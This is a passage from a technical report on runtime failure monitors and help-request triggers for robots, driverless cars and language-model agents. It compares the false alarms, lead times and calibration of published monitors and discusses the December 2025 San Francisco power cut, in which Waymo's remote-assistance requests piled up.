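Li and colleagues compared this method with ensemble disagreement. In a simulated pushing task, the robot succeeded in 94 per cent of runs with the record and 79 per cent with disagreement. It also needed fewer exploratory touches with the record. A simulated drone relied on almost the same number of failed predictions with either method, about 24 in 20 flights, but it refused fewer predictions with the record, 7.8 per flight compared with 12.6.

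They also found a way to measure needless refusals. In a simulated navigation task, the robot acted on a random sample of the predictions the system had refused, to see whether they were right. At one threshold, 31 per cent of these predictions were wrong, compared with 21 per cent of the accepted ones. The system was refusing the less reliable predictions, but 69 per cent of its refusals were unnecessary. When one part of the simulated world had extra obstacles, 72 per cent of the refused predictions were wrong. This method can be used only where a wrong prediction does no lasting harm.

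On a real robot arm, the record brought no measurable benefit. The robot completed 18 of 21 tasks with the record, 20 when it trusted every prediction, and 21 when it rejected some predictions at random. Part of the shortfall came from a faulty probing movement. After that was fixed, the robot completed all 11 tasks with the record, but these samples are too small to show which method works best.

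One of these trials shows why a record of past predictions is a weak safeguard against irreversible errors. The robot had a record of 52 correct predictions about pushing cylinders. It then made one more correct prediction, followed by twelve wrong ones in a row. The twelfth failure lowered the success rate to 53 out of 65, just below the threshold of 0.816, and the system refused the next prediction. With ten times as many correct predictions on record, it would have taken about 120 failures to reach that point. In this trial, each failure meant only that an object stopped a few centimetres from where the model had predicted. If the first failure had destroyed the robot, the system's refusal would have come too late to prevent it.

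*When World Models Lie* (2026) uses recent prediction errors in reachability analysis. Its filter compares each predicted latent state with the one the robot then observes, and estimates how far off the next predictions might plausibly be. It uses the lowest safety value within that range. Larger errors make the filter more cautious straight away, even if the long-term record has barely changed. In the corridor, though, the agent's predictions for cells 0 to 3 would all be correct, so past errors would give no warning of what lies beyond the door.

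## False alarms, early warning and the setting of thresholds

A monitor checks its score again at every step, so a threshold that looks strict for one step can be far too loose for a whole task. Suppose a robot is doing well, but its score exceeds the threshold by chance on 1 per cent of steps. Over 175 steps, the longest run in ThriftyDAgger's ring task, the chance of at least one false alarm is

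$$1 - 0.99^{175} \approx 0.83$$

if the steps are independent. To bring this down to 5 per cent, the designer would have to cut the rate per step to about 0.03 per cent.

Neighbouring steps are rarely independent, because an odd reflection in one camera image will probably appear in the next one too. If the scores rose and fell together in blocks of 25 steps, a run would contain only seven independent opportunities for a false alarm, and the probability of at least one would be about 7 per cent. A designer therefore can't work out how often the robot will interrupt a good run from the error rate per step alone, and has to count false alarms over whole runs.

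### Combining scores over time

A monitor can suppress brief peaks by waiting for confirmation. The one in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only once its score has stayed above the threshold for three frames. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, that rule would cut the chance of a false alarm over 175 steps to about 0.02 per cent. It would also delay the alarm by two steps. If the score in the corridor first crossed the threshold at cell 1, the alarm would come at cell 3, and the lead time would shrink from two steps to zero.

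*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that adds scores up instead. Many robot policies plan several actions at once and replan before carrying them all out, so consecutive plans overlap. Sentinel's first detector, STAC, measures how much the plans disagree where they overlap and keeps a running total. The other asks a vision-language model whether the robot is making progress on the task. Either detector can raise the alarm on its own, which Agia notes may increase false alarms. Sentinel aims to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

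A running total of scores grows even when every step is normal, so a run can cross the threshold just by lasting a long time. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) add up only the most recent scores. In their tests, running totals raised alarms much later than this sliding window did, and single-step scores produced many more false alarms.

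### Calibrating on successful runs

*Conformal calibration* sets a threshold for whole runs instead of single steps. In its simplest form, it works as follows.

1. The designer records $M$ successful runs.
2. For each run, the designer finds the highest score at any step.
3. The designer sorts these $M$ scores from lowest to highest.
4. The threshold is the score in position $\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$, where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of a false alarm per run.
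5. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as its score exceeds the threshold.

With 50 runs and $\delta = 0.1$, the threshold is the 46th lowest score. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 51 places below, between and above the recorded scores. Five of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 in 51, or 9.8 per cent. The steps within a run don't have to be independent, because each run contributes only its highest score.

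This figure is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the designer might have recorded. The true rate for any one monitor will typically be about 4 percentage points higher or lower. With only ten runs, the lowest bound a designer can guarantee is 1 in 11, and a bound of 1 per cent requires at least 99 runs. Römer and colleagues had ten runs for each of their two real-robot tasks.

The calculation uses no failed runs, so it doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses. A monitor that ignored the robot and raised an alarm in a random 10 per cent of runs would satisfy the bound but miss 90 per cent of failures. The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the recorded runs, so it doesn't cover the unfamiliar conditions that a novelty alarm is meant to detect.

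A constant threshold can be too high for the early part of a task, when scores are low. One alternative is a band that follows the average score through the run, with a width calibrated on each run's largest departure from that average. This band keeps the bound on false alarms over a whole run. A simpler alternative sets a separate threshold for each time step, for example at the level that 90 per cent of successful runs stayed below at that step. False alarms then accumulate across steps again, so the bound no longer holds for the whole run.

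Liu and colleagues compared the last two methods for the part of ReAP that scores the present scene. With one robot policy, separate thresholds made the average alarm earlier, moving it from 45 to 15 per cent of the way through a failed run, with missed failures counted as alarms at the end. Balanced accuracy across failed and successful runs fell from 74 to 62 per cent.

### FIPER's two signals

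FIPER, the monitor that Römer and colleagues built, needs no examples of failure. It measures novelty by *random network distillation*. One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. Their outputs usually match on similar observations and differ on unfamiliar ones, so the size of the difference serves as a novelty score. Both networks receive the policy's internal representation of the camera images. Römer and colleagues argue that this filters out irrelevant detail, but such a representation can also leave out something important, as it did for the agent in CoinRun.

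FIPER's other signal is the entropy of the robot's planned actions. The monitor draws between 30 and 256 plans for the same observation, sorts the planned positions at each future step into bins, and measures how widely the plans spread over the bins. If half the plans pass to the left of an obstacle and half to the right, the entropy at that step is 1 bit, however far apart the two routes are. If the plans are spread evenly over 16 bins, it is 4 bits. Variance would be high for two clear routes that are far apart, suggesting great uncertainty even though either route may be fine.

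FIPER adds up each score over a sliding window and raises an alarm only if both totals are above their thresholds. Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table). Many test runs had changed conditions, such as blocks of a different size. The table gives averages over the five tasks and over target false-alarm rates from 1 to 10 per cent. The last column gives the time of the alarm, for caught failures only, as a share of the maximum episode length.

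| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Separate for each step | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both signals | Calibrated band | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both signals | Calibrated constant | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Either signal | Separate for each step | 100% | 5% | 2% |
| Either signal | Calibrated band | 98% | 18% | 8% |
| Either signal | Calibrated constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |
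| Novelty alone | Calibrated constant | 89% | 45% | 18% |
| Planned actions alone | Separate for each step | 92% | 56% | 25% |

With separate thresholds for each step, the either-signal rule caught every failure at 2 per cent of the maximum length, but it also stopped 95 per cent of successful runs, so it was close to stopping every run at the start. It is fairer to compare rules that catch a similar share of failures. With constant thresholds, the either-signal rule caught 93 per cent of failures, about the same as FIPER's main version. Its alarms came earlier, at 20 per cent of the maximum length instead of 30, but it raised false alarms on 57 per cent of successful runs instead of 35.

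The calibrated thresholds raised more false alarms in these tests than intended. The target rates average 5.5 per cent, but the both-signals rule raised false alarms on 16 per cent of successful runs with the band and 13 per cent with the constant thresholds. For the either-signal rule, the theoretical limit is twice the target, or 11 per cent, but the rate with the constant thresholds was 57 per cent. Römer and colleagues point to the changed test conditions as an explanation. They also trained the novelty network on the same runs they used for calibration, and suspect that using separate runs would help. A network's novelty scores are probably lower on runs it has trained on than on new successful ones, which would make the threshold too low.

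The best threshold also depends on how common failures are. For the both-signals rule, switching from the band to separate thresholds catches 19 more of every 100 failures and stops 19 more of every 100 successes. Balanced accuracy is 78 per cent either way. But if only one run in 100 fails, the robot will stop 99 more successful runs for every extra failure it catches. A designer might accept that if a failure would destroy the robot, but not if it would only waste two minutes.

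Requiring both signals is not the best rule for every monitor. ThriftyDAgger acts on either of its alarms, and Liu and colleagues found that ReAP also did better when either alarm was enough, in all four of their simulated settings. In one set of 75 failures and 75 successes, acting on either alarm caught 62 failures with 21 false alarms, while requiring both caught 41 with 6. In another set, of 60 failures and 90 successes, acting on either caught 51 failures with 3 false alarms, and requiring both caught 38 with 1. ReAP learned both of its scores from failed runs, so each is fairly specific to failure. FIPER's signals respond to unfamiliar images and undecided plans, which are also common in successful runs.

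### Rewarding a monitor for waiting

A monitor judged only on accuracy can score well by waiting until a failure is obvious. For example, SAFE, a detector that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a robot policy's internal representations to predict whether a run will fail. When Liu and colleagues trained one version with every step of a failed run labelled as a failure, its balanced accuracy was 80 per cent, but its average alarm came 93 per cent of the way through the run. When they used labels that rose gradually from 0 to 1 over the failed run, balanced accuracy fell to 69 per cent, but the average alarm came earlier, at 64 per cent.

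Römer and colleagues therefore proposed *timestep-wise accuracy*, which gives less credit for later alarms:

$$\text{TWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\text{average of } \left(1 - \tfrac{t}{T}\right) \text{ over failures} + \text{share of successes without an alarm}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the time of the alarm and $T$ is the maximum length of a run. A missed failure counts as 0. A monitor scores 50 per cent if it never raises an alarm, or if it stops every run at the first step. FIPER scored 65 per cent on average.

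This measure still ignores the point of no return. In the basic corridor, which takes six steps, an alarm at cell 0 would get full credit for that failure and an alarm at cell 3 would get half, although both come in time. An alarm at cell 5 would get a sixth of the credit, although it comes too late to help.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, tested how much of a monitor's score could come from the length of a run alone. They replaced the monitor's signals with a step counter calibrated in the same way. A step counter can do well because successful runs usually stop when the task is done, while failed runs continue until time runs out, so an alarm that goes off once a run has lasted longer than most successes will catch nearly every failure.

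The table shows balanced accuracy in their rerun of FIPER's tests. The last column includes only runs still going after a quarter of the maximum length, and only alarms raised by then. On that measure, a clock always scores 50 per cent.

| Task | Clock, whole run | FIPER, whole run | FIPER, first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 73% | 66% | 55% |
| Stacking | 50% | 73% | 60% |
| Pushing a T | 97% | 71% | 53% |
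| Pretzel | 85% | 85% | 67% |
| Pushing a chair | 100% | 97% | Too few runs |

On the T-pushing task, FIPER was not reliably better than chance among the runs still going at a quarter, a half or three quarters of the maximum length. It did give useful early information on the sorting and stacking tasks. The clock's timestep-wise accuracy was not significantly higher than FIPER's on any task, so that measure offers some protection against rewarding delay.

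Sentinel's running total was more exposed to the problem. Under Sentinel's own alarm rule, a clock reached a balanced accuracy of 89 to 100 per cent, and no version of STAC or the vision-language monitor was reliably better. After a quarter of the maximum length, STAC scored between 49 and 63 per cent in simulated T-pushing. Li and colleagues confirmed the cause directly with 816 new runs of another robot policy. The clock's balanced accuracy was 50 per cent when all runs continued to a fixed length, and rose to 97 per cent when runs ended at success.

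### How far ahead the signals look

FIPER's entropy signal is only partly anticipatory. It covers actions up to 16 steps ahead, but FIPER doesn't predict what those actions will lead to. In the basic corridor, every plan the agent draws at cell 3 goes forward through the door, so the entropy is zero. The cell is familiar, so the novelty score is also low, and neither signal fires before the point of no return. The entropy would rise at cell 3 only if the agent were undecided, for example between the door and a side exit, and it would rise just as much if both routes were safe.

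FIPER's two signals therefore don't provide a comparison between a reactive trigger and a fully anticipatory one. ReAP comes closer, because it applies the same learned measure of failure to the present scene and to a predicted one. In Liu and colleagues' four simulated settings, the predicted scene alone scored 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points higher than the present scene alone on a version of timestep-wise accuracy. These gains are small compared with the variation between training runs. In one setting, extending the prediction from 10 to 30 actions lowered the score from 75.5 to 73.6 per cent and made the average alarm slightly later.

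Of the 75 failures, the prediction score still detected 17 that the present-scene score missed, and it missed 4 that the present-scene score detected. Acting when either score indicated a failure also gave better timestep-wise accuracy than relying on one score alone.

### ActProbe

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, dispense with both camera images and repeated sampling. Their monitor computes two numbers each time the policy makes a new plan:

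- **Change of plan:** the average squared difference between the new plan and the previous one, over the steps that both cover.
- **Size of the plan:** the overall magnitude of the commands in the new plan.

A small network takes the history of these numbers, the elapsed time and a description of the task, and outputs the probability that the run will fail. Unlike FIPER, it learns from both successful and failed runs. Huang and colleagues set its threshold by conformal calibration on the highest score in each successful run.

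The tests measured how well each monitor could distinguish failed runs from successful ones using only the first quarter of a run. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Some tests used tasks that the monitor had trained on, and others used new tasks.

| Monitor | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
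|---|---|---|
| ActProbe | 77% | 74% |
| SAFE, best overall version | 76% | 65% |

The two had nearly equal accuracy on familiar tasks, but SAFE's fell much more on new ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the policy's internal representation, which mixes the appearance of a scene with the robot's behaviour. A monitor that learns from that representation can come to depend on the scenes in its training data.

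The first-quarter figures may still partly reflect how long the runs last. The measure takes the highest score within the first quarter of each run. If this means a quarter of the run's own length, a failed run that lasts longer has more steps from which to take that highest score, and ActProbe also receives the elapsed time. SAFE's figures come from the same measure, so the effect may partly cancel when the two are compared.

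A small test on a real humanoid robot was much less encouraging. ActProbe gave the right verdict on 11 of 24 recorded runs of two new tasks, SAFE on 5 and a simplified STAC on 1. Random guessing would get about 12 right. ActProbe had been trained only in simulation and on a different robot, so these results show the difficulty of transferring a monitor more than the value of its signals.

ActProbe's signals are signs of trouble in the robot's behaviour, such as repeated changes of plan or large corrections. A robot that shows them may well be about to fail, but an agent walking steadily through the corridor shows neither.

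### Measuring the warning time

Some studies from late 2026 measure the timing of alarms relative to the failure rather than the start of the run. Liu and colleagues used a vision-language model to estimate when each failure began. The table shows their results for one policy with 60 failed runs of 535 frames each. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published balanced accuracies.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms on successes | Average alarm |
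|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 56 | 78% | 41 frames before the failure began |
| ReAP | 47 | 5% | 24 frames before |
| SAFE, simpler version | 51 | 11% | 10 frames after |
| FIPER | 51 | 12% | 95 frames after |

ReAP was the only one of these four to warn before the failure began without stopping most successful runs, but it also missed the most failures. Unlike FIPER, it was trained on failed runs. The averages leave out missed failures, and the failure start times are only a model's estimates.

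A robot may still be able to recover after a failure starts, for example by picking up a block it has just dropped.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) estimate the point of no return by experiment. They save the complete state of the simulator and the policy at regular intervals during a run, then restart several times from each saved state, letting the robot either carry on or perform a short scripted recovery first. The last recoverable checkpoint is the last state from which at least one of these responses succeeds often enough.

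With one policy, 34 of 66 failed runs had a checkpoint from which carrying on or recovering would succeed at least half the time. The study found no such checkpoint in the other 32, so even a perfectly timed alarm might not have helped if the only responses were to carry on or recover. The estimates are deliberately cautious and may have missed some recoverable states. According to the study, an earlier method, CheckVLA, also looks for the time after which none of a fixed set of repairs works.

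They also calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if an alarm makes it stop and start again. For a detector that catches every failure, the break-even rate is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{saving per failure stopped}}{\text{cost per false alarm}}$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that fail. Even for a detector that recognised every failure immediately, the break-even rate was only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. Standard measures of accuracy and timing approved the real monitors in 61 of 75 cases, but in none of 15 comparisons did acting on their alarms cost less than never intervening.

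These low limits apply to failures that only waste time. Every failed run in the study used up its 220 steps, so stopping early could save only time. The limit would be higher if alarms also prevented irreversible damage. With 66 failures in 481 runs, $p/(1-p)$ is about 0.16. If each correct alarm also prevented damage as bad as the effect of one false alarm, the limit on the false-alarm rate would rise by about 16 percentage points.

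*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports no lead time. It used a monitor to trigger recoveries in 40 trials on a real robot and 40 in simulation. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures on the real robot and 11 of 12 in simulation, and triggered no false recoveries. Zero in 80 trials is compatible with a true false-recovery rate of up to about 4 per cent. The robot recovered from 24 of the 26 detected failures, so these alarms usually came early enough, but the tasks allowed it to try again after something had gone wrong.

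### What a fair comparison would measure

To compare a reactive trigger with an anticipatory one, researchers would have to give both the same trained agent and the same response to an alarm. They would also need three measurements:

- **Failures prevented for the same amount of help.** Each trigger's threshold should produce the same number of requests, or the same false-alarm rate on successful runs. Otherwise a trigger can look better just because it asks more often.
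- **Lead time before the point of no return.** An alarm that leaves too little time for the response should count as missed.
- **Irreversible failures, counted separately.** A trigger that prevents many timeouts should not be able to make up for a destroyed robot.

Evaluations should compare an uncertainty-based trigger with one that fires at random and one that only counts steps, allowing each the same number of help requests, to show how much the uncertainty signal contributes.

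| Study | Same budget for all monitors | Timing measured from | Irreversible failures separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues | No, each at its own best setting | Start of the run | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Compares a range of thresholds | Start of the run | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Same target rates, different actual rates | Start of the run and estimated start of the failure | No |
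| Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues | Same target false-alarm rate | Last recoverable checkpoint | No, all failures are timeouts |
| Ajith and colleagues | No comparison of monitors in operation | Not measured | No |

Some of the missing evidence may already exist in recorded runs. In FIPER's sorting task, a block can fall off the table without landing in its box. The robot can't retrieve it, so Römer and colleagues end the run, but they group it with runs that timed out. Measuring how long before the fall each monitor raised its alarm would be a first test of these signals on an irreversible error. However, the last chance to save the block comes somewhat before the fall.

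## Whether the agent can still stop safely when the trigger fires

In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated driving system shutting down. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) attributes the shutdown to a diagnostic check that could mistake a harmless rounding error for a mismatch in the car's position. The false alarm caused a crash because the car had no safe way to respond to it.

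A trigger is useful only if a safe response remains when it fires. The agent may be able to stop, retreat, or hold its position until a mentor answers. Each of these takes time:

$$\text{lead time} > \text{detection delay} + \text{time to stop or to obtain help}$$

Here the lead time starts when the trigger's condition becomes true. It ends when the agent reaches the last place where stopping instantly would still keep it safe, such as the corridor's door. The detection delay covers sensing, computing and any wait for confirmation.

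If the agent can stand still safely, it needs only enough warning to stop, because the mentor can then take as long as necessary. Otherwise, help has to arrive while the agent can still avoid harm.

### Braking for what is out of sight

For a car, it is easier to state the condition as a distance, because the car keeps moving while it brakes. At speed $v$, with a delay $\tau$ and a deceleration $a$, the stopping distance is

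$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) travels 7.5 m before the brakes act and 18.75 m while braking, or about 26 m in all. If a parked van limits the car's view of its lane to 20 m and a fallen crate lies just beyond, a car that brakes when the crate comes into view hits it at about 8.7 m/s. Even if a faster detector cut the delay to 0.1 seconds, the car would need 20.25 m to stop, slightly more than the 20 m it can see.

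To stop within 20 m, the car must already have slowed to about 12.8 m/s. A reactive trigger won't slow it in time, because a parked van is familiar and nothing unfamiliar is in view yet. Only an anticipatory rule, which takes account of the hidden stretch of road ahead, will do so. This rule just has to keep the stopping distance shorter than the visible distance, which doesn't require an estimate of how likely a crate is.

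The car will slow down for many vans with nothing behind them, but driving 20 m at 12.8 m/s instead of 15 m/s takes about a quarter of a second longer, not counting the time to regain speed. Needless caution wastes much less time when the agent can slow down a little instead of stopping.

Hard braking also carries a risk. The Assembly's overview cites a finding that 58 per cent of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, though this doesn't show how many followed a needless stop. On faster roads, companies testing such cars must now report sustained braking above 5 m/s². To brake no harder than that, the car in the example would have to slow to 11.9 m/s before it reached the van.

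### Keeping a way out ready

If a wall blocks the whole road, a car travelling at 15 m/s less than 18.75 m away will hit it, even if it brakes at once. The roboticists Fraichard and Asama called this an *inevitable collision state*, in which no collision has happened yet but every course of action leads to one. Reachability analysis finds the same states if the designer defines collisions as the bad states.

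*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) cites an algorithm that uses inevitable collision states to trigger emergency braking in crashes between motorcycles and cars. Braking that begins in such a state can make the crash less severe but can't prevent it.

In traffic, whether a collision is inevitable also depends on what other people do. If any oncoming driver might swerve across the road, hardly any state on a two-way street is safe. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) therefore aim for *legal safety*, which means that their car must never cause an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

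Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that nobody could check every traffic situation in advance, so the car should check each planned trajectory as it drives. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) describes a planner that uses the same idea.

1. The planner proposes a trajectory.
2. The system works out every area that other road users could occupy in the worst case that its assumptions allow.
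3. It adds a *fail-safe manoeuvre* to the plan, such as braking to a stop in the lane.
4. If the manoeuvre stays clear of all those areas, the car carries out the next part of the plan and keeps the manoeuvre in reserve.
5. If the system can't find such a manoeuvre, the car rejects the new plan and carries out the one it already has in reserve.

If the car starts with a verified manoeuvre, it always has one available. The trigger fires when the next step would leave the car without a verified manoeuvre, even if no danger is visible. SOOPER makes a similar check with its fallback policy. Even in the harmless corridor, an agent with this rule would not go through the door unless it knew that cells 5 and 6 were safe, because it can't stop on the other side.

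*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) had already shown in test drives that an automated car could make such checks while driving. TUM (2020), the university where the researchers worked, reports that in simulations modelled closely on everyday traffic, the later system's safety module prevented accidents and brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies. It did so without making the car drive worse, which matters because a system based on worst cases could easily brake all the time.

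The guarantee holds only if other road users behave as assumed, so a driver who runs a red light can still hit the car. The check also tests only for collisions, so a stop in the middle of a junction can pass it.

### When a halt is not a safe state

In vehicle rules, a *minimal risk condition* is the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. The California Code of Regulations used to describe it as a "low-risk operating condition". The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, for the rules adopted in April 2026, defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

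A car that stops in a traffic lane may still be hit by another car. It may also block an ambulance, a harm the definition leaves out because it mentions only crashes. The new rules use a separate term, *vehicle immobilization*, for when a driverless car stops in an active lane and can't continue until someone retrieves or drives it. Manufacturers must report how long each such stop lasted, whether the car blocked emergency services or stood on rail tracks, and whether several of their cars stopped at once. They must also explain how their cars reach a minimal risk condition, and how they come to a controlled stop if they can't.

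Moving to a better place is not always safer than staying put. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. According to the Assembly's overview, the car stopped, then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The car had to detect what was underneath it before it could choose safely between staying put and moving.

The distinction between stopping and stopping safely has also caused trouble in international rules. UN News (2026) reports on global regulations that require manufacturers to show that their automated driving systems pose no unreasonable risk. While countries were still negotiating the text, SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering standards body, noted that manufacturers had to report a car's failure to reach a "mitigated risk condition" when one was needed, but not a case in which the car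 reached it in an unsafe place. The draft also did not define an unsafe place to stop, so a halt on a blind bend could count as a success.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs driverless taxis there and designs them to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

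Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026) described how the requests piled up. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026) gives the city's account. The table combines the two accounts.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 14:20 | Firefighters arriving at the substation have to move a Waymo car |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
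| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a stalled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall |
| 18:00–20:00 | The city receives the most reports of problems |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, both report more than 1,500 stalled cars, but this appears to be the number of stops. The Voice of San Francisco reports that some cars stopped more than once. The total also includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers, so not every stop happened at a dark traffic light.

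The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The city warns that its records can't fully separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut. Even so, they show that a stop can do serious harm without a collision. A 40-minute delay could cause irreversible harm to a patient waiting for an ambulance.

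It is unclear how many of the requests were false alarms. In over 96 per cent of the logged stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, but it may have needed a remote assistant's answer first. Waymo told the regulator that nobody could be certain the help had been necessary in every case without an expert review of each stop. Most of these stops would also not appear in California's new immobilization reports. A car that blocks a junction for half an hour and then drives on after a remote assistant answers doesn't count as immobilized, because nobody had to retrieve or drive it.

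### When every car asks at once

Each car's request was reasonable by itself, but hundreds of cars met the same unusual situation in the same few hours. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety quoted by Mexico Business News, called the episode an "operational management failure" in handling a surge of requests.

Suppose, for example, that 800 cars share 20 assistants and each answer takes one minute. On a normal day, each car drives for an hour between requests, so about 13 assistants are busy on average and cars rarely wait. During a power cut, each car drives for only five minutes before it asks again. The assistants can answer 20 cars a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 40 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving, one with an assistant and 34 waiting, so 85 per cent of the fleet is waiting at any moment.

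Avoiding the queue would take more than 130 assistants. Even if the cars were less cautious and drove for ten minutes between requests instead of five, each would still wait 29 minutes out of every 40. KQED reports that Waymo actually has about 70 remote operators for some 3,000 cars across the country, which may be plenty when the cars need help at different times.

The time to obtain help therefore depends on how many other agents are asking, so a designer can't use a fixed number for it in the lead-time condition. A limit on each agent's average rate of requests, like the one in ThriftyDAgger, doesn't control how many agents ask at the same moment. Tests with one robot and one attentive expert can't reveal this problem.

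A car that expected a dark junction could wait at the kerb before reaching it or take another route, although asking earlier would not shorten the queue if every car did it. Waymo detected dark signals five hours before the surge, but suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began, when many cars were already stuck. An anticipatory trigger for the whole fleet could have started a full recall that afternoon. The decision was harder at the time than it looks now. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the power company's forecasts of when the lights would return were too optimistic, and Waymo wanted passengers to finish their trips.

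Waymo has since made changes at both levels. It can mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo director says that cars in such a region don't need to contact remote assistance about dark traffic lights at all. However, this removes a human check at junctions where the car may be wrong. A sudden rise in requests about dark lights now also sets off an internal alert, though it can't give warning before the rise begins.

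California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces that companies must respond to first responders' hotline calls within 30 seconds, and that emergency officials can order cars out of an area electronically. The 30-second limit does not apply to requests that the cars themselves send.

ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and that some ran out of power and needed towing, so even a car that is safe when it stops can't wait indefinitely. ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during emergencies and major events. A setting that alerts cars to a power cut also doesn't prepare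 them for a flood. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars stalled in the streets when heavy rain flooded parts of the city in November 2026.

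## Language-model agents that stop or ask before acting

A driverless car that waits for an answer may block an ambulance, but an agent that works on a computer can usually wait for hours without harming anyone. Many such agents use a *language model*, a program trained to produce text, and are connected to tools that send messages, delete files or spend money. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts them with chatbots. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's mistake changes something outside the conversation, and one irreversible step early in a job can limit every later correction.

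The point of no return is often easier to find here than in the corridor. It comes just before a command such as "send" or "delete" runs. The software around the agent can hold that command until someone answers, so an alarm with no lead time is early enough. Deciding which commands the agent should ask about is harder.

### When a question is worth asking

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, propose that people ask for clarification when they stand to lose a lot by acting now instead of with full information. They call this loss *expected regret*:

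$$\text{ExpRegret}(a) = \sum_{g} P(g)\left[\max_{a'} U(g,a') - U(g,a)\right]$$

Here $g$ is a goal the other person might have, $P(g)$ is its probability, and $U(g,a)$ is how well action $a$ serves it. In the model, the chance of asking rises with the expected regret of the best available action.

Suppose a user tells an agent to send a contract to Alex, and the address book lists two people with that name. The agent is 95 per cent sure which one the user means. If sending it to the wrong person would cost $500, the expected regret is $25, so it is worth taking up $1 of the user's time to ask. If the agent only has to put the contract in Alex's folder, and moving it later would cost 50 cents, the expected regret is 2.5 cents and the agent should go ahead without asking.

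The agent should ask about the email unless its chance of being wrong is below 0.2 per cent. It should never ask about the folder, because asking would do more harm than a mistake. No single uncertainty threshold therefore suits both actions. The calculation assumes that asking removes the risk of a mistake, which isn't true if the advice is poor.

A safe alternative can make asking unnecessary. In one of Tsvilodub and colleagues' scenes, a customer asks a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender can list only the kind the customer probably wants, with a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, or list everything, with a penalty of $\delta$. If the penalty for a wrong guess is 1, the expected regret of the better choice is the smaller of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, so asking is worthwhile only when both are large. For a computer agent, the safe alternative may be to move a file to the bin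 instead of erasing it. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) suggests, without an experiment, that a home assistant could choose the most reversible option when a user's preferences remain ambiguous, or ask only when the consequences are substantial.

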